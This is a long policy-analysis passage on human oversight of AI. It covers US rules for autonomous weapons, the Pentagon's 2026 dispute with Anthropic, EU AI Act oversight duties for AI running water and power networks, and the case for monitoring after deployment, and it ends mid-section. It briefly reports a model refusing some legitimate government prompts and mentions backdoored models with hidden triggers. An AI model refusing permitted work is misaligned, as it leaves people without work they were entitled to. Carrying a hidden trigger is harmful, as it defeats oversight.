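American officials have deliberately kept the standard of human judgment vague. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the right level of judgment depends on the setting. A ship's crew facing an incoming missile over open sea can reasonably leave more to the machine than a drone unit over a suburb can. Flexibility also helps the standard keep up with technology. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that a policy on military AI could be out of date six months after its adoption. But because the standard is flexible, nobody outside the Pentagon can say in advance which weapons it would forbid.

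### Weapons that nobody can call back

A fixed requirement that an operator be able to stop a weapon would forbid munitions that fly beyond radio contact. One philosophical argument holds that such weapons can still be permissible. Nobody can call back an artillery shell, yet most people who accept that some wars are just also accept that a gunner may fire one on good evidence about where it will land. If they are right, being impossible to recall cannot by itself make a weapon wrong to use. The test is whether the person launching it has good enough grounds, at that moment, to expect that it will strike only legitimate targets and will not put bystanders at excessive risk. An autonomous munition could meet that test if it searches a small area for a short time and has a low error rate.

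Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller made a related argument in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), a response to Robert Sparrow's argument about responsibility. Every weapon shifts risk between soldiers and bystanders, and they thought the moral question was whether it does so fairly. They concluded that some autonomous weapons would pass this test, and that the public has a responsibility to regulate how companies design and make them. That conclusion fits a system of review and testing quite well, provided the reviewers apply a demanding standard.

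The obvious objection is that a shell lands within a minute or so at a place the gunner chose, while an autonomous munition may search for an hour and then select a target from what it finds. In that hour, a school bus can arrive or a unit can surrender. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not joined, requires attackers to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military, but they cannot do so if they have no way to communicate with the weapon.

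Planners send a long-range cruise missile to a fixed point they have studied, so they mainly have to worry about who has moved there since. With a searching munition, they also don't know which target it will find. Defenders can point out that cruise missiles also fly for an hour or more and that armed forces have used them for decades, but the added uncertainty about the target limits the comparison. The argument from the shell therefore holds for short searches over ground the commander knows well, and weakens as the search lasts longer and covers more ground.

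### How Directive 3000.09 works

The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not mines, cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles or munitions that an operator steers by hand. Michael Horowitz, the official then in charge of the policy, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. He added that it does not cover early science and technology work, so a laboratory can build and try out an experimental weapon before any senior official reviews it.

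Officials first classify the weapon by how much it does by itself. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a particular group, such as one formation of tanks, but not a general type, such as any tank of a certain model. An autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, a definition close to the ICRC's. The directive calls an autonomous weapon operator-supervised if an operator can stop it in time.

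A weapon's class depends on what it can do and how the military intends to use it. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. The Altius can reportedly recognise and track targets and carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. A drone that could be autonomous therefore operates as a semi-autonomous one. The directive forbids commanders to use or modify a weapon outside its approved class, but the drone's hardware may be the same in both classes.

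Target groups can also break up. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones hunt them down one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that the commander selected or are now choosing targets themselves. If they are choosing targets themselves, the brigade needed a weapon with senior approval, but nobody would have known that at launch.

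Testers try every weapon in either class under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, for instance with decoys or jamming, and look for behaviour that its designers did not expect. The weapon should finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing. When engineers later change the software, testers check that the critical safety features still work.

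The directive calls for developers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, but it sets no numerical limit. It states that this does not mean removing all risk by never firing. A reviewer can therefore demand much more of a weapon that will fly over a town than of one that will guard a ship. The reviewer can also accept a weapon that an outsider would reject, and the directive does not require anyone to publish the error rate.

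**Two reviews.** Unless a weapon is exempt, three senior officials must approve it before formal development begins: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. They examine the design, the risk to people and objects that are not targets, the testing plans and a preliminary legal review.

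The officials decide again before the armed forces put the weapon into service, with the under secretary for acquisition taking the place of the under secretary for research. They now need results as well as plans, so they check that tests have shown that people can exercise judgment over the weapon, that operators understand its limits and can switch it off, that lawyers have completed their review, and that someone will monitor the weapon for changes that could make it fail.

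A munition that searches for air-defence radars without supervision could fail at either stage. The officials might reject the design because nothing in it keeps the munition inside the area a commander has set. If the engineers fixed that, the officials might still refuse to put the munition into service because it dived on an airport's weather radar in trials. A later version that searched for lorries would need both approvals again, because the directive requires a new review when the algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially.

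The directive exempts four classes from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people on board against very fast or massed attacks, and that select only equipment as targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again by attacking only equipment;
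- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as a device that disrupts a drone's electronics.

These weapons still need testing, legal review and approval through the Pentagon's ordinary procurement process.

The directive doesn't explain why it exempts supervised defence against massed attack, but its conditions suggest some reasons. In a saturation attack, the enemy sends more missiles than the defenders can deal with one at a time, and some would land while an operator was still approving the first interception. The other conditions make mistakes less likely or less harmful, since the weapon defends a known place, attacks equipment rather than people, and has a supervisor who can stop it. Such weapons were also familiar long before 2012, so senior officials had less reason to examine each one from scratch. Still, equipment can have people inside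 it. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 were defending their position against what looked like a missile, and a supervised battery that made the same mistake automatically would belong to an exempt class.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. A government is most likely to use that waiver in wartime, when mistakes are also most likely. As of July 2026, Just Security knew of no report that the United States had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, though the Pentagon had not directly denied doing so.

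### New orders in 2026

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The order left Directive 3000.09 unchanged, but it removed a separate set of limits by preventing AI companies from forbidding lawful uses of their products.

NSPM-11, which Trump signed on 5 June, gave Hegseth until 3 September to update the directive and required him to review it every year. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision, and the 2023 version is still the latest public text. The Pentagon may have issued new instructions internally, in which case outsiders cannot tell whether the reviews have changed.

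The speed of the order worried some senators. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth on 12 June to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of any revision that shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment (Gallego (2026)). Horowitz, who had left government by then, was less concerned. He told NOTUS he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons, though he also wanted Congress to pass a law requiring human judgment over the use of force.

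A Pentagon official told NOTUS that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the directive maintains this. The directive sets out how officials can approve weapons that choose their own targets, so its text does not support the official's description if "in the loop" means approving each attack. The statement makes sense only if the officer who activates the weapon counts as being in the loop.

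NSPM-11 defines control differently. It requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and correct problems when necessary. Suppose a drone mistakes an ambulance for a military lorry and attacks it. Twenty minutes later, an analyst reviewing the footage notices the error, grounds the other drones and orders a software fix. This could meet the memorandum's definition because the unit monitored the outcome and corrected the system. Under an approval rule, the drone would have shown its picture to an operator and waited for approval before attacking. The operator might have made the same mistake, but would have had a chance to stop the attack.

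The memorandum allows corrective action early enough to prevent harm but doesn't require it. The 2023 directive is stricter about supervised weapons, whose operators must be able to end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The memorandum's public text includes the order to respect the chain of command, but not the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Much therefore depends on which wording the revised directive keeps.

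The Pentagon is also reorganising to buy and use far more of these weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that planners want it to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027 and intend to send Trump their choice of commander by 7 January. A new unified command needs authority from Congress, but the planners note in their memo that Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't act.

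The command's mission includes building cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. Three senior officials can carefully examine a handful of major weapons, but they would probably struggle to keep up with dozens of drone models whose software changes every few weeks. They would have to decide repeatedly whether updates were "substantial", and a heavy workload would give them an incentive to decide that they weren't.

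### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The AI company Anthropic began supplying its model Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies in 2024. Its terms for the Pentagon always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The Pentagon raised no security objection at the time, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to 200 million dollars.

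That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on a Pentagon-wide AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He accepted that the military makes military decisions and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

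The Pentagon held that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful operations. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but noted that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until the afternoon of 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence contracts, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth applied the label under two laws.

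Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, with opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She stressed that the Pentagon could still choose its suppliers. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. Writing for the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas cited the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

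The evidence in Lin's order only partly supports Katsas's concern. Anthropic has no access to Claude once the model is running on the government's national security systems, so it could not switch Claude off during an operation. But training can still make a model refuse a task. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which used the ordinary commercial version, found that Claude rejected some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A refusal during an attack could do as much damage as a shutdown. However, a buyer can find such refusals in testing and choose another model. Anthropic's lawyer made a similar argument to the appeals court, saying that the government could simply not buy Claude if the model did not suit it (Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)).

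The appeals court's decision leaves one designation in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

Neither court had to decide whether an AI model like Claude could safely control a weapon. Testing under Directive 3000.09 could settle Anthropic's claim that Claude is too unreliable, and the Pentagon's own rules would require it to test such a weapon. The two sides disagree about who should decide. If suppliers decide, a private company can deprive the military of a lawful weapon in wartime. If the Pentagon alone decides, the limit depends on internal reviews that it can rewrite or waive. NSPM-11 settled the matter in the Pentagon's favour as far as policy can. It requires that no company be able to disable a military AI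 system or prevent its use, and it tells agencies, with limited exceptions, to end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against this policy.

### What Congress might put into law

The Senate Armed Services Committee would keep the flexible standard but make parts of it binding. Its draft defense bill for fiscal year 2027 would write the senior reviews into law, so that a defense secretary could not abolish them with a new directive. Liang describes further requirements for autonomous weapons and military AI. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or end its attack, and take manual control if something failed. The system would have to give them adequate data while it ran and keep records of which targets it selected and why.

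The bill would allow an operator to supervise a weapon and intervene if needed ("on the loop") without approving each strike ("in the loop"). It could still be stricter than the directive for weapons that nobody can recall. If "methods for intervention or termination" means that a person must be able to communicate with the weapon, a munition that searches for targets beyond radio range would be illegal. If a timer that ends the search after twenty minutes is enough, the munition could be legal. The Pentagon would have a strong interest in the looser reading.

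The committee also wants a central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially useful because they reveal a fault before it kills anyone. If one unit's drone locked on to a civilian lorry and an operator stopped it in time, another unit with the same drone could learn of the problem the next week. According to NOTUS, the Pentagon would also have to report incidents and share details of its safety tests with Congress, which would give people outside the department some evidence of how the reviews work in practice.

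The bill leaves "appropriate levels of human judgment" undefined, although the added requirements give the phrase more content than it has now. It also relies heavily on the Pentagon's office for operational testing, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds. If the office had to run more tests with a third of the money, the tests would probably be less thorough.

The House Armed Services Committee approved a less specific version on 5 June, the day Trump signed NSPM-11. It would require the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but it leaves more to the department's discretion. The Pentagon could consider a requirement for manual control and decide against it, which the Senate text would not allow.

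On 3 December, members of Congress were still debating whether to add tighter chip export controls to the defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). Neither committee's provisions on autonomous weapons had become law, so the senior reviews were still required only by a directive that the Pentagon can change without a vote.

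## The case for requiring oversight before AI runs infrastructure

Senior officials review American weapons before the armed forces use them, but power and water companies have no equivalent reviewers. Supporters of pre-deployment rules for infrastructure want the law to make sellers and buyers of control software do some of that work. Sellers and buyers would have to ensure, before the software runs anything, that staff can understand it, overrule it and shut it down. The European Union's AI Act includes a detailed version of these duties, but they will not apply until December 2027.

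### Why supporters would not wait for a first failure

A grid operator cannot safely try software that sets voltages across a country on a few hundred customers first, as an airline can with a chatbot, because its mistakes could affect everyone connected to the grid. Operators can use simulators, or run new software beside the old controls without letting it act, but these methods mostly catch faults that someone thought to test for. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power when voltages rose too high and generators disconnected one after another. Europe's association of grid operators called it the first blackout of its kind on the continent. AI did not cause the blackout, but the event shows that a grid can fail in a way that experienced engineers have not prepared for.

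Sharma and Pursiainen base their argument on surprises of this kind. AI learns from past data, and they write that in truly new conditions it may fail to act, fall back on rigid routines, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. An attacker can also tamper with a model so that it works normally until a hidden trigger occurs. A month of successful trials would probably not reveal either problem. Sharma and Pursiainen accept that people also do badly in a crisis, because stress narrows attention and makes misjudgements more likely. They therefore want people to set limits on what the software can do and to be able to take over from it.

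The public also cannot opt out of infrastructure run by AI. Someone who distrusts driverless taxis can take a bus, but a family that distrusts the AI controlling its water pressure cannot switch to another water main. Supporters conclude that the law must set a safety standard on the family's behalf. This is a good argument for some public standard, but it does not show that the standard should involve a human supervisor, since a regulator might protect the family better by requiring stronger pipes.

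One reason to require human control early is that it is hard to add later. Running a plant by hand takes valves that a person can turn, panels that work without the central computer, and staff who have practised. In December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut power to about 225,000 customers. According to Lee, Assante and Conway's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), the companies restored power within hours by sending crews to substations to operate the equipment manually. A utility that had removed its manual controls or dismissed the crews could not have done this. The same controls and crews would be useful if an AI malfunctioned.

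Opponents reply that oversight duties can delay or discourage the use of helpful systems. An AI that keeps water pressure steady may prevent burst mains, so each year of delay could mean more bursts. A small utility might keep its old equipment to avoid the paperwork. These objections are serious when applied to a long certification process, but weaker against requiring a stop control and a simple fallback, which are much cheaper to include in the original design than to add later.

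### Whether a water-pressure controller is a "safety component"

Suppose an AI runs the pumps and valves in a city's water network, reading sensors and adjusting pump speeds every few minutes. Too much pressure bursts old pipes, while too little can let dirty groundwater seep in through cracks and leave fire hydrants dry.

Point 2 of the AI Act's Annex III classes AI as "high-risk" if its maker intends it as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Use by a water company does not by itself make this controller high-risk. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, revised the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The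 legislators explained that software meant solely for purposes such as optimisation, efficiency or convenience has no safety function.

Read literally, the definition covers the pressure controller whatever its purpose, because a fault could burst a main under a busy street. But under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a component of critical infrastructure qualifies only if it performs one of six protective functions, such as detecting danger, limiting harm or supervising another safety system. One of the six is limiting physical harm by controlling how the infrastructure behaves, which fits the controller if its maker sells it to keep pressure within safe limits. If the maker sells the same program to reduce the electricity bill for pumping, and separate relief valves protect the pipes, it probably falls outside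 the definition. The Commission excludes software that only optimises, and wants assessors to consider whether a backup could prevent the harm.

An explanatory passage in the original Act, recital 55, adds to the confusion. As the Austrian regulator quotes it in RTR's *Risk levels of AI systems*, safety components protect infrastructure but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". A fire alarm fits that description, but a controller without which no water flows arguably does not. On that reading, the more a city depended on its AI, the weaker the case for regulating it would be. The Commission does not seem to apply the passage so strictly, since its own examples of high-risk AI include a system that adjusts traffic lights. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, part of its online guide to the Act, gives examples on both sides of the line:

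| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Water | A pressure sensor; a predictor of sewer overflows that affect drinking water | No example given |
| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights; spotting heavy loads on weak bridges | Analysing traffic without changing any signals |
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions on load distribution or shutdown | Forecasting demand; warning operators of a likely outage |
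| Gas | No example given | Predicting pipeline maintenance where separate safety systems still work |

The electricity examples are hard to reconcile. AI that detects anomalies to support decisions about the grid is high-risk, yet the Commission exempts AI that detects anomalies for an operator to check. It also exempts AI that forecasts imbalances between supply and demand because it sees no direct link to harm, though it accepts that a faulty forecast could affect the grid's stability. Blackouts often spread through indirect links, so a test that looks only for direct ones may miss some of the failures that are hardest to rehearse.

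According to the Commission, the controller is high-risk only if a national government has designated the utility using it as a critical entity under the EU's 2022 directive. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm analysis, points out that the same AI falls outside the category when an undesignated company uses it. A city's residents might therefore have the Act's protection while people in a small town nearby, whose utility runs the same software, do not. The maker may not know which utilities are designated. The Commission suggests that a utility can require compliance in its purchase contract without revealing its status.

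A maker cannot avoid the high-risk category just by adding a human supervisor, because in the Commission's view a person's involvement does not change what the AI is for. The Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks, but McCann FitzGerald expects that exemption to be of little use for AI that directly protects infrastructure.

The interpretation in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) could change. In the general part of the guidelines, the Commission acknowledges that its interpretation is not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

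### What the maker must build and the operator must do

If the controller is high-risk, its maker must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. The European Commission's *Article 14* says those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to interrupt it so that it halts "in a safe state".

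In a water company's control room, oversight might mean a screen that shows the pressure at each sensor, the change the AI is making, and a warning when readings fall outside the range in which engineers tested the AI. A manual mode would let an operator set each pump directly. The stop button needs the most thought, because stopping pumps suddenly can send a pressure wave that breaks the pipes. To stop the AI safely, the button would probably hand the pumps to a simple controller with fixed settings rather than switch them off.

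The legislators also wanted makers, where appropriate, to build in operating limits that the AI cannot override, according to a recital on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya. One example would be a cap on how far the AI may raise pressure in an hour. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties themselves, so Article 14 is a weaker basis for requiring these limits than for requiring a stop button.

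Under Article 14, the controller may adjust the pumps hundreds of times a day without an operator approving each change in pressure, provided that someone can understand, overrule and stop it. In the terms used for weapons, the Act requires a human on the loop. The Act does require approval when AI identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. The user may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although governments can waive this rule for police and border work.

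A similar rule would be impractical for routine pressure changes. It would make more sense for commands that cut off a whole district, which are rare and can often wait a minute. Article 14 requires oversight "commensurate with the risks" but does not single out such commands, so a regulator could argue that they need approval, and a maker could argue just as plausibly that an override is enough.

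The utility that uses the controller has separate duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A night-shift operator who must call a manager before pressing the stop button lacks that authority. The utility must also monitor the controller, make sure any input data it controls are relevant and representative, keep logs for at least six months, and tell affected workers before using the AI at their workplace.

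If the utility has reason to believe that the controller poses a risk, it must suspend its use and inform the maker or distributor and the regulator. A utility with no other way to run the pumps would then have to choose between breaking the law and cutting off the water. Article 26 therefore gives utilities a strong reason to keep a fallback, though it does not mention one. Articles 72 and 73 also require the maker to monitor the controller and report serious incidents.

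Article 14 requires that a person be able to override the AI, but Bauer (2026) points out in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that this ability can't be seen in the AI's output and fades when the AI works well. A regulator can see that a utility appointed and trained a supervisor, but this is little evidence that the supervisor could still run the network. Bauer, who heads a compliance firm, wants suppliers to back their promises with payments that fall due if the system fails. A more direct remedy, which neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires, would be a regular drill in which staff stop the AI and operate the pumps themselves.

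None of these duties apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so EU law will require a stop button for some water pumps but not for autonomous weapons. The legislators justify the exclusion in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* by arguing that public international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI, but there is still no international treaty on autonomous weapons. The exclusion is limited to exclusive use. If a maker sells the same pressure controller to a city and an army base, the city's copy is still covered. A contributor to Verfassungsblog warns that national security will be difficult to separate from ordinary public security in practice. A government might, for example, place a power station that supplies both homes and a naval port in either category.

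### The delay to December 2027

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, and moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and the other uses in Annex III. The new date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

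The legislators postponed the rules because the technical standards, the guidance and the national enforcement authorities were all behind schedule. Makers often show that they comply with EU product law by following an agreed standard. Without one, each maker would have had to work out what "effectively overseen" means for a pump controller, and in some countries it would have had no regulator to ask. The legislators concluded that keeping the original date risked a significant and unjustified increase in costs.

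In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year delay to the EU's AI rules. Opponents included 127 civil society groups and trade unions, which described the Commission's wider plans to loosen digital law as the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. They were mainly concerned about privacy and other rights, rather than water or power. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities also expressed concern about postponing the high-risk rules while AI was changing so quickly.

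For infrastructure, an exemption for existing products may matter more than the sixteen-month delay. A maker that lawfully sells one unit of a controller before the new deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Utilities often keep control equipment for fifteen years or more, so a model first sold in November 2027 without a safe way to stop it could still be running a city's pumps in the 2040s. According to McCann FitzGerald, AI that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030, which should cover some municipal water departments but not private utilities. Because a significant redesign would end the exemption, makers also have a reason to leave flawed designs alone.

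The delay is easier to defend for documents and conformity assessments, which depend on the missing standards, than for basic controls. A utility does not need a European standard to know that it must be able to turn the AI off. Legislators could have kept that requirement on the original timetable and postponed the rest. Bauer argues that, until December 2027, contracts will determine whether a human fallback is real, if anything does. A large utility can probably negotiate for a fallback, but a small utility may have to accept whatever the supplier offers.

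### What other governments require

In December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies published voluntary guidance for operators that is closer to the daily work of a control room than Article 14 is. The agencies want utilities to ask whether they need AI for a task at all, and to test it away from live equipment first. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run a plant by hand. Many utilities will get AI as a feature of equipment they buy for other reasons, so the agencies advise them to make suppliers disclose it.

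Montana took a different approach with its Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025. The Act restricts the state's power to limit people's lawful use of computers, and it also covers AI that controls critical infrastructure. As introduced, the bill would have required operators to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time, and some summaries still describe the law that way. The enacted text omits that requirement and instead requires the operator to develop a reasonable risk management policy "after deploying the system". The policy must take account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but a plan the operator has prepared under federal rules is enough. A Montana utility could therefore give an AI control of its pumps before writing down what to do if it fails,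 which supporters of rules that apply before deployment want to prevent.

Nuclear regulation is much stricter, and most of it predates modern AI. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (2023) describes four levels of autonomy. At the lowest, AI offers insights that do not affect control of the plant. At the second, people check and carry out its recommendations. At the third, AI operates equipment under human supervision, and at the fourth it operates equipment without supervision. The commission expects to examine AI more closely at the higher levels, but the plan does not permit or forbid any of them.

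An older American regulation comes close to an approval rule. Apart from the main controls, equipment that can affect a reactor's power may be operated only with the "knowledge and consent" of a licensed operator at the controls. But reactors must also have protection systems that shut them down automatically, without anyone's consent. Nuclear regulators therefore require a person's consent for actions that could increase the danger, but not for the action that most reliably reduces it. That distinction would also suit an AI that can both raise water pressure and cut it in an emergency. The regulation may not last in its present form, because President Trump ordered a complete revision of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules in May 2025.

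South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026, almost two years before the EU's infrastructure duties are due. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in certain fields, including energy supply, drinking-water production and nuclear facilities. Companies that provide such AI must have a risk management plan, measures to protect users, and human management and supervision. Because the definition depends on the AI's possible effects, a Korean maker would find it harder to avoid the law by describing a controller as an energy saver. But the list refers to producing drinking water, so it covers AI in a treatment works more clearly than AI that controls pressure in water mains. The law also describes human supervision in less detail than the EU's Article 14, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the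 first year.

### What engineering standards add

Laws that require a "safe state" leave engineers to work out how to reach one. Two 2024 documents from ISO and IEC, which write many of the world's engineering standards, help with this. One of them, ISO/IEC TR 5469, covers functional safety, the branch of engineering that aims to ensure protective equipment works when needed. It discusses using AI within a safety function, using AI to design one, and using conventional safety functions to keep AI-controlled equipment safe.

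The last arrangement suits the water network best. The AI adjusts the pumps, while a separate device with no AI reads its own pressure sensor and cuts the pumps back if the pressure passes a fixed limit. Mechanical relief valves provide further protection. Engineers then have to prove that a simple device works, which they have decades of experience doing, instead of proving how a neural network will behave in every situation.

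Some rough arithmetic shows the benefit. Suppose the AI would cause dangerously high pressure once in ten years, and the separate device fails on one in a hundred of the occasions when it is needed. If the two failures are independent, dangerous pressure reaches the pipes about once in a thousand years:

$$\frac{1}{10\ \text{years}} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{1000\ \text{years}}$$

These figures are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the AI and the device failing independently. If both read the same faulty sensor, both may miss the same surge, and the real risk could be close to once in ten years.

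Like any preset limit, the device depends on its designers' foresight. If it checks only for high pressure, it will not detect when an AI leaves a hilly district with too little pressure, so the designers must also set a lower limit. They may still miss a harmful combination of settings that are each acceptable alone.

The European Commission counts backups when deciding whether AI is a safety component, so a utility that installs good conventional protection independent of its AI may free that AI from Article 14's human oversight requirement. That is reasonable if the protection covers every serious way the AI could cause harm. If it covers only high pressure, the city could lose its right to a supervised AI even though the AI could still cause serious harm in other ways.

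The other document, ISO/IEC TS 8200, covers how to keep automated AI controllable. According to Sharma and Pursiainen's summary, it emphasises observing the system's state, transferring control, reacting to uncertainty and verifying that control works. Article 14 requires that a person be able to intervene, but it does not describe how control passes to them. Suppose two sensors fail at three in the morning and the AI can no longer estimate the pressure in part of the city. The operator needs to know the current pump speeds, which readings to distrust and roughly how long the reservoir will last. Until the operator confirms taking over, something else must keep the pumps steady. If no one responds within, say, two minutes, the simple controller should take over and sound an alarm elsewhere.

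Neither document requires a utility to do any of this. TR 5469 is a technical report, which only gives information, and TS 8200 is binding only if a law or contract adopts it. But buyers can use both to write more precise contracts. For example, a utility could withhold payment for a controller until its own night shift has taken over from the AI in a test, with two sensors disconnected, and kept the pressure within limits until morning.

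## The case for monitoring after deployment

Critics of pre-deployment rules would let companies deploy most AI without prior approval, then have them keep records of what it does and correct it when something goes wrong. They doubt that a regulator can know in advance which safeguards a new system will need. Several governments have accepted part of this argument, and the EU has included a monitoring cycle in the same Act that requires human oversight.

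### Why wait for evidence from real use

In its 2023 white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the British government chose not to give its AI principles legal force at first, because "rigid and onerous legislative requirements" could hold back innovation and slow the government's response to later advances. It also refused to class all AI in critical infrastructure as high-risk, because some uses, such as finding superficial scratches on machinery, can be fairly harmless.

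A water company knows its pipes and its night shift, and the software's maker knows how it trained the model, but a regulator mostly knows what those two companies write down. The original AI Act required the European Commission to impose a single template for makers' monitoring plans. In July 2026, EU legislators gave some weight to this difference in knowledge when they removed that power in the Digital Omnibus and made the template voluntary, so that makers could have a system "tailored to their organisation". But the company that knows most about a fault may also prefer to keep quiet about it, which is a reason to make reporting compulsory.

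Real use also reveals faults that tests miss. In December 2023, a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards at an odd angle. Minutes later, a second Waymo hit the same pickup. The software had wrongly predicted which way the pickup would move. The collisions injured nobody, and Waymo had corrected the software across its fleet by mid-January. Test engineers could hardly have anticipated every way a vehicle might be towed improperly. But as the second collision shows, cars running identical software can repeat a mistake until someone notices it.

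Requiring human approval can cause deaths as well as delays. Automatic emergency braking would be useless if the driver had to approve it first. Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, found in 2017 that cars with this braking and a collision warning ran into the vehicle ahead about half as often as cars without them. This is good evidence for letting proven automation act alone, but weaker evidence for deploying unproven automation, since carmakers test their brakes at length before selling them.

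Fixed rules also become outdated. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before the release of ChatGPT, and legislators had to add general-purpose models during the negotiations. The legal paper *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* finds that this left a contradiction over whether the Act concerns a finished AI system or the model inside it.

In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the American policy analyst Adam Thierer argued that experiments with new technology should "generally be permitted by default" unless there is a compelling case that they will cause serious harm. A national blackout would seem to meet that exception. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can predict AI's harms well enough to design rules around one forecast. They instead favor resilience, society's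 ability to withstand failures and recover from them.

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology early on but don't know what to change, and that by the time they know, change has become slow and expensive. Software is one of the easier technologies to change, since a maker can update a thousand controllers overnight, but an update cannot bring back manual valves or trained crews once they are gone.

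### From a log entry to a fine

Monitoring is a cycle of logging, detection, reporting, investigation, correction and penalties. Suppose an AI controlling a city's water pressure raises it too high and bursts the main that supplies a hospital.

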